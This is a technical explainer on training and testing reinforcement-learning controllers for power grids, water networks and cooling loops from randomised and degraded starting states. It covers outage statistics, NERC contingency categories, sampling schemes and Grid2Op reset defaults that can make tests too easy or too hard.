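# Training and testing learned controllers from randomised and degraded starting states in power grids, water systems and similar plants

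## Learned controllers and the states they start from

A learned controller is a control rule produced by training rather than designed by an engineer. It is usually a neural network, and it is usually trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts on a simulator, each action receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward in later runs. The plant is the physical system under control, such as a power grid, a water network or a cooling loop, and the plant model is the simulator that stands in for it. Each simulated run, or episode, begins at a starting state and ends at a time limit or a failure. The starting state is the full condition of the plant when the controller takes over.

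Developers mostly start episodes with the plant in good order. A real controller may take over a grid that lost two lines in a storm an hour ago, or a water network whose tanks ran down overnight. A good score on ordinary days is weak evidence of how the controller will behave in those conditions.

### A grid example and a water example

Inside a substation, transmission lines, generators and loads connect to metal conductors called busbars. When they all connect to the same busbar, the substation acts as a single electrical node. Moving some of the connections to a second busbar splits the node in two, and power takes different routes through the surrounding network. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that an operator cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer, because physics alone determines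 the flows. The operator can pay generators to change their output, which is expensive, or change the connections, which costs almost nothing.

When a line carries more current than its rating, a controller can often relieve it by reconnecting a few elements at a nearby substation, but choosing which ones is hard. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 possible switching actions at a substation with two generators, one load and four lines, and more than 65,000 configurations at some single substations in its larger test grids. The controller must also act quickly. In the benchmark used in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), protection disconnects a line once its overload has lasted more than three five-minute steps, or immediately if the loading passes twice the limit. The lost line's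 power then shifts onto neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn.

In the water example, which is slower, pumps fill tanks, tanks supply homes, and the controller decides which pumps run and how fast. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), a suite of simulated control problems, includes a task of this kind in which a municipal network's supply has to stay steady while household demand rises and falls. The existing controller is normally a simple rule that starts a pump when a tank falls below one level and stops it above another. Such rules are hard to replace. *WaterAdmin* (2026), a study of AI agents running a simulated network with three tanks and 92 demand points, leaves the tank-related pumps to the built-in rules of EPANET, a standard water-network simulator.

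The starting state affects how long a controller has to respond to a fault. In an invented example, a tank with a floor area of 400 m² supplies a town that draws 300 m³ an hour, and two pumps each deliver 200 m³ an hour to the tank. The water level rises by 25 cm an hour with both pumps running and falls by 25 cm an hour with one broken. If one pump is broken, a controller that takes over with 4 m of water in the tank has sixteen hours to act before the tank is empty, compared with two hours if it takes over with half a metre.

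### How far learned controllers have got

Most of the evidence on learned grid controllers comes from simulators, and the tools in control rooms mostly give advice. In 2025 NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, interviewed nine grid operators and six vendors about software that searches for better switching configurations. According to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, such tools are live at 13 transmission operators but are confined to test environments or limited control-room support. NESO also found that only a handful of operators have begun to implement machine learning. When it registered the project, NESO wrote that no network analysis tool in the industry optimised topology automatically in real time.

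The best-documented advisory tool is GridOptions, at the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes an optimisation method that recommends switching actions to operators for later the same day or the next, so the tool is not a learned controller in the sense used here. A TU Delft thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, places this generation of tools in "assistance mode". Reinforcement learning is closer to practical use in Germany, where the research project *InnOpTEM* has developed it as one of four approaches to switching in the transmission grid. For now, the four approaches serve mainly as decision support.

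At least one grid operator uses closed-loop control, in which software acts without waiting for a person. At the Swiss operator Swissgrid, an AI tool decides how much balancing energy the system needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that the company put the tool into operation between January and May 2025, after an earlier advisory version that operators hardly used. He does not say that the tool uses reinforcement learning, and buying balancing energy is a different job from switching substations, so the case is not evidence that a reinforcement-learning policy has run a transmission grid.

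Outside the grid, RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that commercial buildings have begun in recent years to use AI that automatically adjusts heating and cooling, but it again does not name the method. The water results in *Gym4ReaL* and *WaterAdmin* come from simulations.

Learning does not always improve a controller, even in simulation. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, a competition on a simulated 118-node grid, with a controller that tries out candidate actions on a forward simulation and contains no learned decision rule. It completed 189 of 208 unseen test weeks. They also tried learned components in three places. None brought a detectable benefit, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They limit the finding to the models and features they tested, which seems right, but it is still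 a reason to compare any learned controller with another controller, or with taking no action, from the same starting states.

### The decision process and the training objective

Reinforcement learning treats control as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state $s$ is the condition of the plant at one moment. The action $a$ is what the controller does, such as moving a line to another busbar or changing a pump's speed. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores the step. *RL2Grid* uses a weighted sum of three terms: one for keeping the grid running, one for spare capacity on the lines (negative when they overload), and one for the cost of changing generator output and for energy losses.

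"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Suppose two grids have identical currents and the same overloaded line, but the overload has just begun in the first grid and is in its third step in the second. If the overload persists, the protection rule above disconnects the line after fifteen minutes in the first grid and after five in the second. The state therefore has to include the overload counter, as well as the timers that stop a controller from switching the same line twice in quick succession. Anyone who starts an episode from a damaged grid has to set these too.

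A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the function that turns what the controller observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Its expected return from a given starting state is

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of an episode that starts in $s$ and follows the policy, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Training needs a single number to push upwards, and it gets one by averaging over starting states:

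$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\,V_\pi(s).$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting-state distribution, the probability of beginning an episode in each state.

Papers tend to say little about $\mu$. Van der Sar and colleagues leave it out of their definition of the decision process and write the objective for a single starting state. Marchesini and colleagues include it and describe it as uniform. Taken literally, a uniform distribution over the states of a 186-line grid would leave about half the lines out of service in a typical start, and grids are not operated that way. In practice the simulator's reset function determines the starting state, as in Grid2Op, the open-source simulator from the French operator RTE on which both *RL2Grid* and the AI4RealNet challenge run.

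The weights in $\mu$ determine which policy scores higher on the training objective. In an example where 99% of episodes start from a healthy plant and 1% from a damaged one, policy A scores 100 from healthy starts and 0 from damaged ones, so $J = 99$. Policy B scores 98 and 90, so $J = 97.9$. A has the higher $J$ even though it fails every time the plant is damaged. B overtakes it only when damaged starts make up more than about 2.2% of the total. If there are no damaged starts, a policy's score on a damaged plant has no effect on $J$.

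### What nominal starts leave out

A nominal start is a starting state with all equipment in service and all quantities in their usual range. Trouble can still develop later in the episode, so training from nominal starts exposes a controller to some stress, but not much. In tests from nominal starts, the controller's score includes credit for long stretches that almost any controller could have handled.

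*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) points out that far from the grid's limits the best action is often to do nothing, while near an overload the quality of the decision is crucial. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) ran several controllers through 100 held-out episodes of three weeks each on a small 14-substation grid. A controller that never acted still kept the grid going for five and a half days on average, and for at least a week in 26 episodes. Their trained neural network completed 37 episodes, against 3 for inaction. The network is clearly better, but its average survival time reflects both its good decisions and the days when there was nothing to decide.

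The shortage of damaged states in the training data gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, the policy causes overloads by mistake and learns from them. As it gets better at avoiding them, its new experience contains fewer and fewer damaged states, so there is little data to correct the policy if its behaviour in those states drifts.

Dmitruka and Freivalds partly address this by skipping the stable periods in training. They then fitted a decision tree to the network's choices, using only states in which some line was above 85% of its limit. The tree completed 59 episodes, more than the network itself, and they list this filter among several possible reasons. But the stressed states in their data still come only from ordinary episodes, so a grid that begins with a line out and its generators near their minimum output may never appear. RAND warns more generally that an AI could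 act erratically in an emergency that its training data represent poorly.

### Four things a test can vary

Claims that a controller is "robust" can rest on quite different experiments. Writing the plant model as an update rule makes the differences exact:

$$s_{t+1}=f_\theta(s_t,a_t,w_t),\qquad o_t=h(s_t)+\varepsilon_t.$$

The function $f$ moves the plant forward one step, $\theta$ holds its fixed physical parameters, and $w_t$ represents outside influences such as demand and storms. The controller receives measurements $o_t$, which may contain an error $\varepsilon_t$.

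Varying the starting state means changing $s_0$, for example by beginning an episode with a tank one-fifth full and the larger pump broken. Few published studies of infrastructure do this directly. *WaterAdmin*, for instance, starts every pump at its base speed.

Varying the plant's parameters means changing $\theta$. For example, EPANET calculates a pump's output from a curve relating flow to pressure, so lowering that curve by 10% simulates a worn pump for the whole episode. Equipment status and equipment characteristics are easy to confuse. A sensible convention is to treat whether a pump is on or off as part of the state, and how well it performs as a parameter.

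Disturbances during an episode, including changes in demand, enter through $w_t$. In the AI4RealNet challenge, each of three regions has a hidden schedule of sudden line outages, with a mean gap of 30 hours and a mean duration of two hours. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its controllers on different demand schedules with identical plant dynamics, so its results don't show how the controllers would perform on a worn or damaged plant.

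Corrupting the measurements changes $\varepsilon_t$ but does not directly change the plant. For example, if a level sensor sticks at 3 m while the tank drains, the controller receives no signal that it needs to pump. NESO lists vulnerability to perturbed data among the general weaknesses of machine learning for grid switching, separately from fragility to changes in the network.

Degraded starting states are still needed when episodes include disturbances such as outages, because the controller influences which damage it meets. The AI4RealNet rules cancel an outage attempt if any of the region's target lines is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues exploited this by deliberately holding one such line open in each region. Over 764 simulated weeks, their controller met 62 of these outages, compared with 2,378 without this tactic and 3,513 for a controller that only reconnected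 lines, all on the same random seeds. They point out that the counts measure exposure to outages, not how well a controller withstands them. When an episode starts with the damage already done, every controller faces the same damage at the outset.

### Degraded starts and brittleness

A degraded start is a starting state with equipment out of service, limits nearly or already exceeded, reserves depleted, or an unusual configuration. Depleted reserves are the easiest of these to overlook. In the runs by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, some episodes ended because the generators could no longer adjust their output as the grid required. At the end of those episodes, the generators could reduce their output by a median of 79 MW, compared with 151 MW at the end of completed episodes. Peak line loading showed no such drop in the failed episodes. It measures the strain on the lines, so an operator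 cannot use it to judge how far the generators can still reduce their output.

A controller is brittle if it fails from recoverable starting states that differ modestly from those on which it does well. A starting state is recoverable if at least one permitted sequence of actions could prevent failure, so the definition excludes hopeless situations. It also excludes situations far outside the controller's training. If a controller has only ever seen intact grids, failing with half the lines gone is a different fault from failing when one familiar substation is wired differently.

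The decision tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds shows what might cause the second kind of failure. Its first test is which busbar a single element is connected to. One large branch covers almost 90% of the sampled states and always gives the same switching action. They warn that such rules may generalise poorly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. Their test episodes do not isolate this case, so the warning remains unconfirmed. Starting the simulator with those connections and a range of loads would isolate it.

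Training and testing a controller from degraded starting states takes six steps, and their order matters because an early mistake spoils the later ones. The first step is to choose degraded states that the real plant could reach. The second is to set the simulator to those states, with every counter, timer and tank level consistent. The third is to check that the plant model still holds there, because a policy will learn to exploit a simulator's errors. The fourth is to train the controller, and the fifth is to test it from starts that training never used, with comparators run from the same states. The sixth is to work out, for each failing start, whether the controller was brittle, no controller could have recovered, or the model was wrong. If the model was wrong, the simulator needs to be corrected.

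## Choosing which degraded states to sample

Outage records, maintenance logs and planning rules list faults, but a simulator starts from the values of variables, such as which lines are in service, the water level in a tank and the water temperature. A developer therefore has to translate each fault into values for the variables it changes, then decide how often to sample each combination.

### From faults to state variables

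In a grid, the main variables are the status of each line and generator, the busbar each element connects to, the loading of each line, and the time of day, which largely determines demand and solar output. In a water network, they are tank levels, pump status, closed or burst pipes, and demand. In a thermal plant such as a cooling loop, they are temperatures, flow rates and the remaining cooling capacity.

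One fault often changes several of these at once. When a fault occurs on a busbar section, protection opens the breakers around it and everything connected to that section goes out of service. *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires planners to simulate the removal of every element that protection and other automatic controls would disconnect. It makes sense to apply the same rule when generating starting states.

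| Fault | Status to set | Quantities to vary with it |
|---|---|---|
| Line trips | That line out | Loading of the other lines, generator output, time of day |
| Busbar section fails | Every element on the section out, or moved to the other busbar | As above |
| Pump fails | That pump out | Tank level, demand, hours since the failure |
| Pipe bursts | Extra outflow, or a closed pipe once a crew has isolated it | Tank level, demand, hours since the burst |
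| Chiller fails | That chiller out | Water temperature, flow, heat load, outdoor temperature |

A degraded state also depends on the time since the fault, which is easy to leave out. In the earlier tank example, the level falls by 25 cm an hour with one pump broken. A controller that takes over immediately might find 4 m of water, and one that takes over six hours later would find 2.5 m. If a developer draws pump status and tank level separately from ordinary records, most samples with a broken pump will have a full tank, because the level was recorded when both pumps were working. Time also changes the state after a burst. Hours after a crew has isolated the pipe, the leak has stopped, but the pipe is closed and the tank is low.

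### N-1, N-2 and the planning standards

Grid planners write N for the full set of components, so N-1 means one component is out, N-2 means two are out, and N-k means k are out. The unit being counted varies. Zhou, Dobson and Wang (2022), in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs*, point out that NERC's k counts devices, whereas the simulation package PSSE can treat everything that one protection scheme disconnects as N-1. A claim to have tested "all N-2 cases" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester names the unit. The paper counts lines, as does the arithmetic below.

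The version of the NERC standard now in force is TPL-001-5.1, which took effect in July 2023. It sorts contingencies, which are sudden losses of equipment, into these categories:

| Category | Before the event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal system | None |
| P1 | Normal system | Loss of one generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device (which supports voltage) or pole of a DC line |
| P2 | Normal system | A line section opens without a fault, or a busbar section or breaker fails |
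| P3 | One generator out, system adjusted | Loss of one more component |
| P4 | Normal system | A fault, and a breaker that sticks |
| P5 | Normal system | A fault, and failure of a protection component that has no backup |
| P6 | One circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole out, system adjusted | Loss of another such component |
| P7 | Normal system | Loss of two circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a DC line |

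Rarer and larger losses go on a separate list of extreme events. The list includes losing a whole substation, every line along a shared corridor, or a large body of water that cools power stations.

The categories describe events, but a controller that takes over afterwards starts from the state left by the event and the protection systems. The middle column also matters. In a P6 case, the grid loses one line, operators adjust generation or connections, and the grid then loses a second line. If it loses the second line before operators make any adjustments, NERC classes the same two losses as an extreme event. The same lines are out in both cases, but the generator outputs and the loads on the remaining lines differ. A list of starting states that records only line status would treat the two cases as the same.

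Each category also has its own performance requirements. After a P1 event, with some exceptions, a planner may not rely on cutting off customers to bring the grid back within its limits, but after a P6 or P7 event it may. A test of a learned controller needs a similar distinction, or it will count a reasonable response to a severe event as a failure.

A successor, TPL-001-6, is in development. NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) traces it to a federal order about inverter-based resources, such as solar farms and batteries. Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, reports that the final ballot closed on 23 July 2026. The update's late-August list of standards with future effective dates does not include TPL-001-6.

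### Counting the candidates

Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, in *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading*, trained a switching controller on a test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and five-minute steps. That grid is small enough to count by hand. The number of ways to lose $k$ of its 20 lines is

$$\binom{20}{1}=20,\qquad \binom{20}{2}=190,\qquad \binom{20}{3}=1{,}140.$$

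A day has 288 five-minute steps, so 190 possible double outages give 190 × 288 = 54,720 combinations of outage and start time. At one second per run, testing them all would take about fifteen hours, which is practical once but not for every new version of a controller. A grid with 186 lines has 17,205 pairs of lines and nearly five million combinations of pair and start time.

These totals assume one day's demand and leave every substation in its usual configuration. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues count all the ways to switch lines and split substations, and get 2<sup>20</sup> line patterns, roughly a million, multiplied by about 1.4 billion substation configurations. They say most of these combinations either split the grid into islands or leave the power-flow equations without a solution. The developer checks separately whether a particular combination can exist, when putting the simulator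 into that state.

A developer can also vary the outages carefully but forget to vary the time of day. Most of the time series supplied with the Grid2Op simulator begin at midnight, according to Grid2Op's *Environment* documentation. A test that always starts these series from the beginning therefore covers only midnight, when demand is usually low, out of 288 possible start times in the day.

### How often each class would occur by chance

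Suppose each of the 20 lines is out of service 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that exactly $k$ are out at a random moment is

$$P(k)=\binom{20}{k}(0.005)^k(0.995)^{20-k}.$$

This gives about 90.5% for no outage, 9.1% for one, 0.43% for two and 0.013% for three.

If a developer draws 10,000 starting states with these probabilities, about 9,050 will have every line in service, 43 will have two lines out and one will have three. There are 190 possible pairs of lines, so about 150 of them will never appear among the 43 double outages.

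### Lines that fail together

Real lines do not fail independently. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) examined 14 years of records from a large North American utility, whose network they modelled with 614 lines. They grouped the automatic outages by start time and separated the first outages in each group from any later ones. In 8.4% of the groups, the sequence began with two outages in the same or adjacent minutes.

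They then calculated how often coincidence would produce this. For this they treated first outages as independent random events at a rate of about 368 a year, which they estimated from the longer gaps between outages in the records. Given one outage, a second would have to start within a three-minute window to look simultaneous in the records, and the chance of that is

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{3\times 368}{525{,}600}\right)\approx 0.002,$$

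where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The observed figure is about 40 times higher.

The two lines in a pair also usually shared a substation. In 55% of the double outages they met at one substation, and in another 20% they ran in parallel between the same two substations. In 9% the same line failed twice, and in the remaining 16% the lines had no substation in common. When Dobson and colleagues drew pairs at random, weighting each line by how often it failed, 97% had no substation in common.

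Zhou and colleagues merged parallel circuits into single lines and found the same pattern in 14 years of data from the Bonneville Power Administration, in the north-western United States. Pairs of lines that share a substation make up 1.5% of the 139,128 possible pairs, but 81% of the 392 double outages observed. Sets of three lines with no shared substation make up 96% of the possible triples, but only one of the 127 triple outages observed. The two studies share authors and probably much of their data, so the second is weaker confirmation than it appears.

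A common-cause fault is a single event that puts several components out of service. Storms can cause one, but the layout of substations seems to matter at least as much, because a fault on a line usually disconnects only that line, whereas a fault on a busbar or breaker can disconnect several. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024), which also uses Bonneville data, attributes 15% of the outages in patterns of three or more to lightning, 12% to automatic remedial schemes and 6% to failed terminal equipment. In other plants, a common-cause fault may be the loss of a power supply shared by two pumps, or of a cooling tower that serves several chillers.

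These records count outages that begin together, whereas the 0.5% in the example is a share of time. Outages that begin together add to the time both lines are out, and a small share of them is enough to change the result. If two lines on the same towers were each out of service 0.5% of the time, and their outages were independent, both would be out for 0.0025% of the time, or 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each line's time out of service came from faults that take out both, they would be out together for at least 0.05% of the time, or more than four hours a year.

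The sample should include multiple outages on separated lines as well as on connected ones. Those on separated lines are rarer, but Dobson and colleagues found that further outages followed 25% of them, compared with 16% of those on connected lines.

### Drawing faults together with their conditions

Weather can make outages coincide even when no single event hits two lines. *Towards Simulation and Risk Assessment of Weather-Related Cascading Outages* (2017) models each line's failure rate as a function of weather and conductor temperature. As a simpler, invented example, suppose storms occur 1% of the time, and each of the 20 lines is out 10% of the time during storms and 0.4% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the lines fail independently within each kind of weather. Each line is still out about 0.5% of the time overall.

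| Lines out | Same rate all year | With storms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| One | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Two | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| Three or more | 0.013% | 0.33% |

Outages of three or more lines become about 25 times as common, and nearly all of them happen during storms. A developer who adds triple outages to a calm spring day is therefore testing a situation that hardly ever arises and leaving out triple outages during storms.

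In the utility data, too, each outage led to more further outages on average in sequences with a weather-related cause (0.55) than in other sequences (0.13). Dobson and colleagues caution that some of those extra outages may come from the storm hitting several lines separately, with no line causing another to fail. This distinction matters little for choosing starting states. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) observes that operators have to deal with closely spaced outages whether or not one caused another.

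Heat works differently, because it strains the plant as well as breaking parts of it. Take a cooling loop with three chillers, each able to remove 500 kW, and a heat load of 1,000 kW. On a mild day the loop can lose one chiller and still just remove the load. On a hot day the load might rise to 1,150 kW while each of the two remaining chillers removes only 450 kW, leaving a shortfall of 250 kW. If the loop holds 20 m³ of water and the water absorbs all of that heat, it warms by a degree about every five and a half minutes. The hot day changes a parameter (how well the chillers perform) as well as the state, and the test record should list both.

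Grid planners in North America now have a separate standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1). It requires them to select a heat event and a cold event from at least 40 years of temperature data, each among the 20 most extreme by three-day average across the zone. Planners then adjust demand, generation, transmission and power transfers to match each event. *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025), a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists simultaneous generator and line outages and reduced equipment capacity among the adjustments. The "normal" P0 case in a heat study can therefore already be a degraded start in the sense used here. The requirements take effect in stages, and Coyne gives April 2030 as the deadline for the first assessments.

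Maintenance is the other condition that developers tend to leave out. Of the 42,561 line outages in Dobson and colleagues' data, 10,942 were automatic and the other three-quarters were planned. A starting-state distribution built from fault statistics alone would omit the planned outages, although they are ordinary conditions in which a controller might take over. Operators try to schedule these outages for periods when the grid can spare the equipment, so their timing is not random. NERC therefore has planners study selected planned outages under the peak or off-peak demand expected at the time, and then add a P1 event.

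These dependencies suggest drawing the conditions first:

$$p(c,m,f)=p(c)\;p(m\mid c)\;p(f\mid c,m).$$

Here $c$ stands for the season, hour, weather and demand, $m$ for the equipment out for maintenance under those conditions, and $f$ for the faults that occur given both. A developer with too little data to estimate the last term can still sample whole historical days, including each day's weather and maintenance, and add faults at a rate that depends on the weather.

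### Four ways to choose the states

Developers can draw starting states uniformly from a list, in proportion to fault probability, by severity class, or from recorded events and simulated runs. For the 20-line grid, the first three methods give very different mixtures. The table shows the expected number of starts of each kind in a sample of 10,000. The shares in the bottom row are invented because a developer has to choose them.

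| Scheme | No outage | One line | Two lines | Three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over every outage of up to three lines | 7 | 148 | 1,406 | 8,438 |
| Fault probability, independent lines | 9,046 | 909 | 43 | 1 |
| Severity class, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Uniform sampling needs no failure data, and it can turn up combinations that no engineer thought to list. But triple outages make up 84% of the sample simply because there are more possible triples. Uniform sampling also spreads outages too widely across the grid. On the network that Zhou and colleagues studied, about 98% of uniformly drawn pairs would have no substation in common. A controller trained on such a sample therefore spends most of its training on emergencies that the plant almost never has.

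Sampling by fault probability produces starting states like those seen in service, so the average score estimates performance in service, provided that the probabilities are right. Each line needs its own outage rate, because the rates in Dobson and colleagues' data ranged from zero to 23 a year, with a mean of 0.92. At that mean, 14 years of records give about 13 outages for a typical line and far fewer for the reliable ones, so the individual rates are noisy. To address this, *Bayesian estimates of transmission line outage rates that consider line dependencies* (2020) estimates each line's rate with a model that accounts for dependence between lines. It also counts several failures of a line on the same day as one, because they often have the same cause. Even with perfect rates, sampling by fault probability yields few severe starts. Drawing more double outages from lines that share a substation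 makes the locations of the outages more realistic, but severe starts remain scarce.

Severity classes solve the shortage by fixing how many starts each class receives. With 2,000 double outages, each of the 190 pairs appears about ten times. The developer can use the NERC categories as classes or measure severity directly. Zhou and colleagues review methods that score each outage by how far it pushes line flows or voltages past their limits and keep the highest-scoring outages. They also describe Random Chemistry, which begins with a large random outage that causes a cascade in simulation and repeatedly shrinks it until removing any component would prevent the cascade. The method can find small, dangerous combinations that nobody would have listed.

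The weakness of severity classes is that a severe state for the plant is not always a difficult one for the controller. A grid with two lines out at four in the morning may need no action, while a grid with one line out at the evening peak, when the generators are already at their limits, may need exactly the right switching action within minutes. Scores based on overloads have a related problem, because they rank a large overload that one obvious action removes above a smaller one that is hard to fix. The developer also chooses the share of each severity class in the test, so the overall failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in service unless the classes are reweighted by how often they occur.

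Harvesting states from recorded events avoids having to construct the combinations, because each event already includes the real weather, demand and maintenance and the dependencies among them. The supply is small, however, and excludes events that have never happened. The 14 years of Bonneville data contain 392 double outages, 127 triples and 23 quadruples, and the grid changed over that time. Outage records typically give only the start time, the two ends of the line and a cause code, so line loadings and generator outputs have to come from another archive.

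Simulated runs can supply many more states. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues describe a cascade on the 14-substation grid, in a run with no switching, that begins when an overload disconnects the line between substations 1 and 4. A second line disconnects two steps later. One step after that, two more lines disconnect, one of them at more than three times its limit, and part of the grid becomes an island. A controller started from the state saved after the first disconnection has ten minutes before the next loss, and one started after the second has five. Both states have realistic loadings on the surviving lines, which a developer would not get by simply switching off the disconnected lines at midnight.

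However, the harvested states depend on which controller was running the plant. A cautious controller will rarely enter the states that a careless one visits. It helps to harvest from several controllers, especially if they include weak ones and one that does nothing, and to add random outages during the runs. The harvested states will still reflect any errors in the plant model.

For a grid of 20 lines, a sensible plan is to list all single outages, draw double outages by class with extra weight on lines that share a substation, and include some uniformly drawn pairs in case the failure data are incomplete. Harvested states can supply the loadings and generator outputs. The developer should label each starting state with the scheme that produced it and the probability of drawing it, because neither can be worked out from the state afterwards.

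## Putting the simulator into a degraded state

A sampled state such as "line 7 out, evening peak" sets only a few variables, but a simulator needs a value for every variable before it can start. The remaining values come from defaults, from solving the model's equations, or from simulating the hours before the controller takes over. Badly chosen values make the test easier or harder than the emergency it represents.

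A usable starting state is complete, consistent and reachable. It is complete if someone has deliberately chosen a value for every variable that affects what happens next, consistent if those values together satisfy the model's equations, and reachable if the real plant could have arrived there through its own physics, protections and operation.

### What a reset accepts

Until version 1.10.2, Grid2Op could only begin an episode with every element connected. Its reset function now takes these options:

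| Option | What it sets | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | Which record of demand and generation to play | Most records start at the same hour |
| Initial state | Line status, busbar connections, generator adjustments and similar | The reset does not check that the change is legal |
| Start step | How far into the record the episode begins | The simulator skips the earlier steps without simulating them |
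| Start date | The date and time shown in the first observation | It changes the label, not the position in the record |
| Thermal limits | The rating of each line | The new ratings stay in force in later episodes |
| Episode length | The maximum number of steps | It applies to one episode only |

Of these options, the initial state is part of the starting state, thermal limits are parameters of the plant, and the start step selects the demand that the controller will face. A test record should list all of them.

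In Grid2Op, the tester writes the initial state in the same form as an action. This state can change equipment that the controller may not touch, and it can break the switching rules. That is sensible, because storms don't follow those rules either, but it also lets mistakes through. Some records already include an initial state. The simulator combines it with the tester's, using the tester's values where the two conflict, so a start can contain changes that the tester never asked for. Choosing the "ignore" method prevents this. The documentation's example uses "force", which the 1.10-series source code rejects with an error.

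According to the documentation, the usual midnight start also narrows early exploration. If an untrained policy lasts ten steps on average, nearly all its early experience comes from the first hour after midnight. Drawing the start step at random spreads that experience across the day and week. Grid2Op's tool for running several simulations in parallel has a function that does this by skipping a random number of steps, up to 2,016 (one week).

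When a reset skips steps in the 1.10-series code of Grid2Op, it moves the record forward without simulating them, then solves a single step with no action. No line trips and no battery runs down during the skipped hours, so an episode that starts at 18:00 combines evening demand with the counters and battery charge of a freshly reset grid.

### Variables left at their defaults

Some of the most important variables do not appear on a plant diagram. The table lists common ones, the value a reset typically gives each, and what goes wrong if that value is incorrect.

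| Variable | Typical value after a reset | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| How long a line has been overloaded | Zero | The controller has too long before protection acts |
| Delay before a line can return to service | Zero | The controller can undo the fault at once |
| How long a generator has been off | Zero | The controller must wait to restart a generator that is ready |
| How far a generator is from its schedule | Zero | Reserves look intact |
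| Battery charge | A fixed share of capacity | Reserves look intact |
| Recent starts and run time of a pump | Zero | The controller can restart a hot motor at once |
| Heat stored in pipes and exchangers | Normal operating value | Cool metal absorbs heat that it could not absorb in the real plant |

The first five rows describe the behaviour of Grid2Op's 1.10-series code. At each reset, the code sets the overload counters and switching delays to zero, solves the grid, and sets them to zero again. According to the newer documentation, the overload count still starts at zero when an episode begins partway through a record, even if a line is already above its limit.

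The zero reconnection delay can invalidate a test. Suppose a tester uses the initial state to disconnect a line, intending to represent a fallen conductor. Because the delay on that line is zero when the controller takes over, the controller can reconnect it with its first action and pass a test meant to measure how well it manages without the line. If the outage is instead part of the record, as a hazard with a duration, the simulator blocks reconnection until the time is up. It does the same for simulated attacks on lines.

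Default settings can also make the controller look worse than it is. Where the simulator enforces minimum off times, the default generator timer marks a generator that has been idle all day as having only just stopped, so the controller can't restart it until the full minimum has passed.

Reserves are harder to set than line status. A tester who wants generators to start with little room to reduce output can request a generator adjustment in the initial state, but the 1.10-series code limits it to what the generator could ramp in one step and applies the rest over the following steps. The initial state can also set the power that batteries exchange with the grid, but not the energy they hold. A separate parameter sets their initial charge, as one percentage for all batteries. To start with one battery empty and the others full, a tester must either change the simulator's internal variables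 or first run a simulation that drains that battery.

### Finding out what is missing

Grid2Op's source code contains a useful list of hidden variables, in the function that copies a saved observation into a second simulation to make forecasts. The function restores line ratings and status, overload counters, switching delays, maintenance schedules, generator adjustments, limits on wind and solar output, battery charge, and the state of any simulated attacker. It doesn't restore how long each generator has been on or off. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, a copy of the simulator's release notes, records a fix in version 1.11.0 for an observation reset that had left out some attributes. A tester's list of variables will probably have gaps too.

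A save-and-restore test can reveal variables missing from the saved state, even without a list of what should be there. The tester runs the simulated plant from normal operation through a fault, saves the state, and lets the run continue. The tester then loads the saved state into a fresh simulator and repeats the actions and disturbances that followed the save, with the same random seeds. If the two runs differ by more than rounding error, the saved state is missing something. The repeat has to run long enough for the missing variable to have an effect. For example, a missing reconnection delay changes nothing until something tries to reconnect the line.

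### A fresh count for an old overload

Under AI4RealNet's three-step rule, a line disconnects when its overload count reaches four. Suppose the controller takes over when a line has already been overloaded for two steps, but the reset gives it a count of zero. If the overload continues, the counts run as follows:

| Time since takeover | Correct count | Count after the faulty reset |
|---|---|---|
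| 0 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 4, line disconnects | 2 |
| 15 minutes | | 3 |
| 20 minutes | | 4, line disconnects |

With one action per step, the controller should have two actions to remove the overload, but the faulty reset gives it four. If the remedy takes three switching actions, the controller passes the test but would lose the line on the real grid. A policy trained from such starts would also learn that an inherited overload always leaves plenty of time.

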